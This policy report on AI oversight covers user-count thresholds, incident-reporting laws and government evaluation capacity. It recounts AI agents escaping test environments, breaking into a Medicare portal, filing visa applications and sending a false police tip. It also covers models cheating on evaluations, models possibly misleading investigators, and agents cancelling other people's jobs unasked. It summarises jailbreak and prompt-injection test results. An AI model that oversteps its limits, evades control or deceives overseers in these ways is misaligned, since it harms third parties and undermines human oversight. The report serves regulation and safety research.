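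Their argument is strong for agents, but computing thresholds are still useful. Röttger and colleagues point out that the most capable models may pose catastrophic risks that wide use alone would not create, and computing power is an early, imperfect sign of capability. The proposed criteria are also harder to apply. A court can check whether training took 10^26 operations, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about how autonomous an agent is. A narrower test, such as whether an agent can make payments or run code without asking its user, would be easier to enforce. The EU already lists autonomy and access to tools in Annex XIII, but as factors for the Commission to weigh, not as a trigger.

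None of these rules works well for software that people run themselves. A company that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, does not see who uses it afterwards. Röttger and colleagues left personal copies out of their count because they did not expect such copies to add millions of users to any one model. OpenClaw does not disprove this expectation, since its users could choose among many models, but it shows that an agent can spread widely without a company that can count its users. Matias and Zhang propose collecting incident reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, instead of relying on its developer.

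### Why lawmakers still use thresholds

Thresholds spare small companies, and Röttger and colleagues consider it unreasonable to make every provider report its users. They would set the threshold so that most companies can tell without much analysis whether they exceed it. They prefer to count users rather than staff or revenue, because a small company can serve many people. In Zalando's case, the General Court also accepted user numbers as an appropriate way to identify platforms that pose risks to society. Zalando, which had argued for a qualitative test, has appealed.

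An even stronger reason for threshold rules is that legislators can pass them before a product becomes popular. The Digital Services Act came into force two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When ChatGPT passed 45 million users, the EU had to decide whether an existing law applied, rather than pass a new one while more than 100 million people were using the product. New York's council had no such rule when Uber arrived, and it acted only after Uber had gained many customers who could object.

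A second, lower threshold could shorten the delay. Röttger and colleagues propose something similar, with one threshold for companies to report their numbers and another for judging a model's risk. For chatbots, a service with 3 million users might have to publish monthly user figures, and the regulator would have to decide its legal category. ChatGPT's category would then have been settled before it reached 45 million users, and the four months for compliance could have begun as soon as the count arrived. A lower threshold would also cover many products that never surge, but the burden would be small if they only had to report a number.

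## Incident reporting that must exist before a surge

An agency needs an incident channel to learn that something has failed, because user counts show only how many people a failure could affect. The channel needs a named recipient, a definition of the harm or failure to be reported, a deadline and a form. In 2026 several AI companies found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during testing or internal use. As Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script*, the companies largely decided for themselves what to report and when.

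### The parts of an incident channel

| Part | What somebody has to settle | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count, and whether near misses do | Companies report different things, as Uber and Lyft did in California |
| Reporter | Whether developers, businesses that use a model, or anyone can or must report | The agency hears only from the companies with most to lose |
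| Recipient | Which office receives reports | A report waits in a general inbox |
| Deadline | How long the reporter has, and from what moment | Warnings arrive after use has multiplied |
| Evidence | Which logs to keep, and for how long | Nobody can reconstruct the event |
| Investigation | Who investigates, and with what access | The company investigates itself |
| Feedback | Who hears what the investigators learned | Other companies repeat the failure |

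Keeping evidence is the most urgent part, because a company cannot recover logs that it has already deleted.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers what a reporting channel is for and whether a regulator should run it. A regulator can require companies to report, but they may disclose as little as possible. An agency that only studies accidents may hear more, but it depends on voluntary reports.

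Documents that companies already publish are a poor substitute for incident reports. Researchers who looked for 307 AI incidents in company filings found four (1.3%). Companies use filings mostly to inform investors of matters that could affect their finances, and an event can badly harm a few people without affecting a company's finances.

### Counting reports against use

Suppose a chatbot's users hold 10 million conversations in one month and send the regulator 100 reports of harm. A year later, they hold 40 million conversations in a month and send 200 reports. Reports have doubled, but use has quadrupled, so the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per million conversations.

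That does not prove that the chatbot has become safer, because people report only some of the harm they experience:

reports = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that people report

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Share of incidents that people report | 20% | 10% |
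| Incidents | 500 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 50 | 50 |

In this example the chatbot is as dangerous as before, but four times as many people are harmed. The share of incidents that people report could fall during a surge if early users know where to complain and later ones don't. It could also rise suddenly after a news story. An agency can estimate the share by surveying a sample of users about incidents they experienced and comparing the answers with the reports it received.

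An agency can use total harm to see how many victims need help and how many staff it needs, but it must know the rate of harm to tell whether a product is getting safer. It can't calculate that rate without exposure data, which federal crash reports on robotaxis lack.

### A channel that was ready: vaccines in 2021

The United States had a working channel for reporting health problems after vaccination before it began vaccinating people against COVID-19. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System since 1990. Anyone can submit a report, and the people giving COVID-19 vaccines had to report serious problems.

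Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine came into use in early March 2021. On 13 April the CDC and FDA recommended a pause because six women had developed a rare brain clot together with a low platelet count. People had received nearly seven million doses, so the known rate was a little under one case per million. At that rate, it takes about 3.4 million doses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, which is more than any ordinary clinical trial gives. This is the same calculation RAND used for robotaxi deaths.

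The agencies could act on six cases partly because they knew how many doses people had received. Clots of this type with low platelets are also so unusual that a handful stood out. European regulators had already linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, so American doctors and officials had some idea of what to look for. An AI product's harms may be harder to pick out, because people received bad advice and lost money to fraud long before chatbots existed.

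The pause produced better data. By 23 April, when the agencies lifted it and added a warning, they had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million doses. The known rate had doubled in ten days, partly because publicity led doctors to recognise and report more cases. The agencies also used the pause to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients, which a channel that only collected reports would not have done.

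### Australia's Medicare portal in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

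| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
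| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the website had a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. It later apologised and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

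The 92 days consist of 54 before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 before it told Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three, but the prime minister's office would still have learned of the breach 66 days after it happened. The longest delay came from OpenAI not noticing what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that delay. Such a deadline may even give a company a reason not to look for breaches. A duty to monitor agents, or to search past runs at regular intervals, would shorten that delay directly.

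*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two episodes at Anthropic that had the same pattern. During tests in May and August, a model that could not load a practice copy of a government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

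Delays of this length matter more when use is growing fast. Downloads of public tools for agents doubled every seven or eight weeks until February 2026. At that rate, use would triple in the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email.

### What the laws require companies to report

| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
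| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Published |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois make little difference if the definition excludes most events. California's definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the law, covers four situations:

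- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
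- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under California's AI safety law, an incident that hurts nobody and causes no more than $1 billion in damage can be reportable only if a model deceives its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was physically hurt, and California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

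State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California's SB 53 handles some parts of incident reporting well. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can amend a report when they learn more, so they need not wait for a finished investigation. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. But the form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. None of these measures exposure, such as how much the model was used. Unless the office asks for more, the anonymised summaries it will publish each year from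 2027 will therefore give the number of incidents but not the rate.

### The EU's disputed definition

The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the definition may not cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury, serious property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or infringement of fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance isn't binding.

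This uncertainty has already affected what the office receives. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a more recent security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but it did not have the formal report, which has to describe what the company did to fix the problem.

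The EU has an advantage because its AI Office can demand more information than companies volunteer. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and asked both companies for information on their security, external testing and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests in October. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

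### Control incidents and near misses

No American federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and days later it put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

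NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the company never explicitly prohibited it. An event also counts if it hurts nobody or affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the attacker gave the instructions.

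A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment but be stopped by a second barrier.

Here is how the rules would probably apply to four events of 2026. California officials decided the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta say no breakout has clearly met the definition in the state laws, and the remaining entries are inferences from the definitions.

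| Event | State laws | EU AI Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Disputed | Control incident |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably not | Unclear | Control incident |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Control incident |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |

The only definition that fits all four is therefore in the voluntary guidance, which the agencies published after the events. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

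Counting near misses lets an agency detect a change in danger sooner than counting harms, because near misses are more common. Suppose AI agents cause one serious breach and 100 near misses a month. If the danger doubles, the agency would see the change within a month, because a rise from 100 near misses to 200 could not easily be chance. Two breaches instead of one could easily be chance, so the agency might need a year or more to detect the change from breaches alone.

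Near-miss reporting works only if near misses share causes with the harm the agency wants to prevent. What counts as a near miss also depends heavily on judgement. A company with sensitive monitoring may report thousands of blocked attempts, while a company with no monitoring reports none and appears safer. Comparisons between companies therefore need to account for how much agent activity each one monitors, and how.

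### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. It makes seven recommendations, which the table sets beside the weaknesses that the 2026 events exposed:

| Recommendation | Weakness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | State laws mostly wait until someone is hurt |
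| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Most of the known breaches happened there |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI chose to allow an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Services Australia depended on OpenAI to identify the agent |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records |
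| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia |
| Make developers fix failures, check that they have, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

California's SB 53 already covers part of the recommendation on internal use, since it applies to models inside the company. The law's high threshold for harm excluded the Hugging Face breach.

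Independent investigation matters because a company that investigates itself chooses what to examine. GovAI acknowledges that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but says that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An AI agent's own account of an event may also be unreliable. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account against records it could not have altered. The federal guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did.

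A government could hire investigators after a surge has begun, with some delay, but it could not recover missing records from the months before or work out later how many near misses a company had in its first year. If legislators can pass only part of the package early, requirements to keep data and count near misses should come first. Sharing lessons needs less new law because developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for channels that get usable warnings to the right people in time. But companies that choose what to share with competitors may leave out their most embarrassing failures.

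### Candid reports and lawsuits

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late, briefly or not at all. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, so the legal risk is real.

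One response is limited legal protection, often called a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they report in good faith. The deposit would give them a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing event.

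How much a safe harbour weakens victims' claims depends on what it protects. If it protects only the report, victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. If it protects the event, a company could avoid paying for harm by reporting it, which would be hard to justify to the people harmed.

American aviation uses the narrower approach. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, the separate agency that enforces the rules. The protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. This seems a reasonable model for AI near misses, which usually have no victim to compensate. Accidents that cause harm are different, because the people harmed need evidence for their claims.

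SB 53 offers weaker protection. The public cannot obtain incident reports under California's records law, but the Attorney General can receive them and pass them to other agencies, so a company is protected from bad publicity but can still be prosecuted. Outside researchers will see only the yearly summaries, which limits what they can learn.

Current criminal law may threaten companies less than they fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. But civil claims for negligence don't require that proof. Legislators should probably test a safe harbour before making it permanent, as GovAI proposes, because nobody yet knows whether it would bring in reports that companies would otherwise withhold.

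### When reports multiply

An incident reporting channel that works with 40 reports a month can fail with 1,000. Suppose an office can fully review 80 reports a month, and reports double every month as AI use grows. The office could first screen each report in a twentieth of the time a full review takes, then fully review only the one in 20 that seems serious.

| Month | New reports | Backlog if staff review every report in full | Work if staff screen first, measured in full reviews |
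|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 16 |
| 4 | 320 | 320 | 32 |
| 5 | 640 | 880 | 64 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2,080 | 128 |

Without screening, the office falls behind in the third month, and by the sixth it has a backlog of more than two years of work. Screening lets it keep up until the fifth month. An agency could use the extra time to hire people, but screening does not solve the problem if growth continues. When reports to the US system for vaccine side effects rose more than tenfold in 2021, staff gave priority to reports of deaths and serious illness.

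Screening also produces mistakes. A short description can make a serious event look minor, and the developer, the victim and a newspaper reader may each report the same event. Services Australia had to find OpenAI's message among everything else the public had sent. A separate address for developers, with a rule about whom to alert within a day, would have cost very little and saved most of the nine days the news spent inside the government.

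Broader definitions of an incident produce more reports to review. If companies had to report every near miss individually, an agency could overlook the few reports that need immediate action. It could instead ask for a full report within days when someone is harmed, and a monthly table of near misses by type, along with the number of hours the company's agents ran. It could then ask for details of any type of near miss that became more common.

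In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the sorting of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 already sets a rough priority, since the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An overloaded office would probably stop reviewing the public's reports first.

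### Reports from users and businesses

Dropping the public's reports would be a serious loss for oversight of products such as OpenClaw, which no company monitors. Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone involved in deploying a model. They also warn that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reporting less burdensome and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

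Businesses that deploy a model often hold the best evidence about an incident, because they have logs of what the model did for customers. A small business may not know whether an odd result came from the model, its own software or a customer's request, so a useful form would let it describe the event without assigning blame. Legislators could require reports from businesses above a certain number of users and make reporting voluntary for the rest.

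Ordinary users may not know that an AI agent caused the problem, which company made it or which agency to tell. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no obvious way to recognise that a false tip came from a model under test. A form for the public should therefore ask for things people can observe, such as the date, the website or app, what happened and any messages they kept. An agency could ask large providers to link to the form inside their products and let users attach the conversation.

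The federal guidance asks developers to set up their own channels where people affected by an incident can report it. This may get a fault fixed quickly, but it leaves the developer to decide whether the government hears about it. An agency could prevent this by requiring developers to report how many complaints they receive and to send copies of the serious ones.

Who should do what remains an open question. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) identifies areas for future work that include information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, the businesses that deploy their models and the people who use them.

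## Testing capacity that must exist before a surge

An agency learns from incident reports what has already gone wrong. Testers can find some faults earlier, but only if they have evaluation capacity, meaning the people, tools, access and baselines to test an AI system and report on it while the results are still useful. The tests may take a few days, but preparing for them takes months, during which a product can spread widely.

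### What testers have to prepare

Testers need an access agreement with the company that specifies which version of the system they get, how early they get it, and whether they can look inside the model or only send it prompts. They need secure computing so that an agent under test cannot reach real systems. They also need staff, tasks that the model did not see in training, and human baselines (results from people who attempted the same tasks). Testers and the company must also agree on how to publish results, or the company may be able to delay unwelcome ones.

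The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, has posted dated updates on its work since early 2024. Those updates and some later cases give rough lead times:

| Requirement | Real case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 | 4 months |
| Access to models | The UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly in April 2024 and published their first joint pre-release test in November | 7.5 months |
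| Test set | AISI designed, built and secured its hardest simulated network | 5 months |
| Secure computing | AISI tightened its security after an accident in 2026 and resumed most testing | 1 to 2 months |
| Human baselines | An expert would need about 20 hours for AISI's smaller simulated network | Probably weeks, because testers also have to find the experts |
| Publication | The UK and US institutes reported on a new Chinese model in July 2026 | 7 days |

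An ordinary agency might take longer than these well-known institutes, but access can come sooner when companies are willing. By February 2024, for example, AISI had begun testing some models before their release.

An agency has to hire staff before it can build tests, and these two steps alone take about nine months. If use doubles every two months, roughly as downloads of agent tools did, it grows about 23-fold in that time. To be ready at 10 million users, an agency would have to start hiring when there are about 440,000.

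### DeepSeek: 253 days from release to report

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. R1 was free and useful to a person working alone, so its use could surge without a network effect, as ChatGPT's did.

The US government published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 253 days after the release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update from May and the newer V3.1) with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

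| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cybersecurity | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94%, American models to 8% |
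| Planted instructions meant to hijack an agent | Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% (almost 11-fold) since January. If growth was steady, they doubled about every ten weeks. CAISI did not say how many downloads there were, and downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model, as OpenClaw showed.

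DeepSeek had published the models, so access did not cause the delay. The weak safeguards were probably there from the start, since the most secure model was the May update. For most of the period, CAISI lacked an instruction to run the test. The White House gave it one in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, 184 days after R1's release, and CAISI published its report 69 days later. CAISI may have started work before the plan came out, but it tested V3.1 and published the results within about six weeks of that model's release. An agency with a standing duty to test any model that spreads quickly could have reported on R1 in the spring.

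A report in the spring would have reached businesses while they were still choosing a model. By September many had built products on DeepSeek's models, and nobody could withdraw the downloaded copies.

### Testing in the week of release

Government testers were much faster in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, seven days after the release and four days before the planned download date.

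The two institutes tested only cyber capabilities. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

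Because the institutes worked quickly, their tests covered less. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. They could report within a week because Carnegie Mellon University had already built that benchmark, AISI had already built the network, and both institutes had results from other models for comparison.

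Pre-release access can save more time. AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, about a week before its launch (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

| Model | Results published | Growth in use by then, at DeepSeek's average rate |
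|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 253 days after release | 11-fold |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 14 days after release | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 days after release | 7% |

Real surges are often fastest in the first few days, so the last two figures are probably too low for a product whose use grows rapidly from launch.

Even a test shortly before release can be too late. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

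### How tests wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all pass it. AISI's network tests went through this in eight months:

| Date | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Four released models have finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |
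| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra finishes all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12 |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the last of these as AISI's hardest network so far. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls, and its designers planted no route for a model to find. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

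OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the test went from impossible to easy in one generation of models. A perfect score also gives only a lower limit on ability. By the calculation RAND used for robotaxi deaths, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row mean that it would probably pass this test at least 78% of the time, but they don't show how much harder a network it could handle.

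Recording time and cost can keep a test useful for longer. The two Astra models had the same pass rates, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both ran with their cyber safeguards off, against a network that nobody was defending, and a set-up error gave them extra starting access. The results therefore measure the models' ability in favourable conditions, not what a member of the public could do with them.

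Models also improve while testers are building the tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy. Testers would have to design tests well beyond what current models can do, and start on the next test before models have beaten the present one.

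Cheating and computing limits can also make scores misleading. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power. A result means little unless the tester publishes the computing limit and checks how the model reached its answer.

An agency can still use a test that closed models already pass to anticipate what downloadable models may soon be able to do. AISI found that the best downloadable models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an agency has a few months after a closed model passes a test of a dangerous ability before anyone can run a similar model without supervision. AISI cautions that the gap may not hold for the latest jumps in ability.

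### Harms that appear only at scale

Testers usually give one copy of a model one task at a time. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, argues that wide use has effects that nobody can predict from the model alone. One example is monoculture, where so many people rely on one or a few models that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Another is a cascading failure, where one agent's mistake sets off more mistakes in connected systems such as financial markets.

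Suppose that ten banks use AI to spot fraud, and that each model has a 1% chance of missing a new kind of scam. The chance that all ten banks miss it is 1 in 10^20 if they use unrelated models, but 1 in 100 if they all use the same one. A test of any single bank's system would give the same result in both cases. Network effects make it more likely that the banks share a model, because they draw people towards the same product.

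Wide use also exposes faults too rare to show up in a test, as it did with the blood clots after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, it will give about 100 a day when people hold 100 million conversations a day with it.

Agents can also get in one another's way while each behaves sensibly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes tests in which 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish, and server A could handle six jobs and server B two. All nine were told that A had just recovered from a failure. Every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose A, so B stood idle and only six jobs finished, although eight could have. Any one of the nine could have guaranteed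 that its own job finished by switching to B.

All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread out the requests for two of the models. A single-agent test would have found nothing wrong, since it is reasonable for an agent to choose option A when told that it works.

### Teams that check less

Companies often divide a large task among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In two programming tasks, each team had one manager and eight coders, and the researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

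One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of cases to be caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the result showed which one the agents gave up. The other task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and also attract views. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below the single agent's, in percentage points:

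| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good score for one agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave elsewhere.

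Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news task.

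Having agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best, and usually brought teams close to the single agent's score. Ten further tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave broadly similar results for Opus 4.1 but smaller gaps for most other models. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour.

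### Agents that serve different people

After a surge, agents that belong to different people will compete for the same appointments, budgets and bookings. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They compared one agent that served everyone with a group in which each person had their own agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when agents could message one another:

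| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often. The gap remained when the request concerned safety, such as needing to eat early because of medication.

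When the number of researchers sharing a computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Some of the failures had simple causes. In the group orders, an agent often paid before reading a message that contained the request. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they only reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 groups to 95%, above the single agent.

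The scenarios deliberately made people compete, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The single agent also saw everyone's requests, which strangers booking at the same clinic probably wouldn't accept. Paliskara and colleagues add that a designated leader may not exist where agents meet by chance.

### What a population-scale test would look like

Srinivasan and colleagues used teams of up to 12 agents, and Paliskara and colleagues used up to 52. A population-scale test would put hundreds or thousands of agents into the same simulated market, calendar or network. Testers would then vary one condition at a time:

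- the number of agents, for example 10, 100 and 1,000
- the share of agents that run on the same model
- whether the agents can message one another
- whether one of them is faulty or passes on false information

The tests would measure what the whole group achieved, how the worst-off users fared, and how many other agents each faulty agent made faulty. The fault spreads if that last number is above 1 on average, just as a new app spreads when each user's invitations bring in more than one new user.

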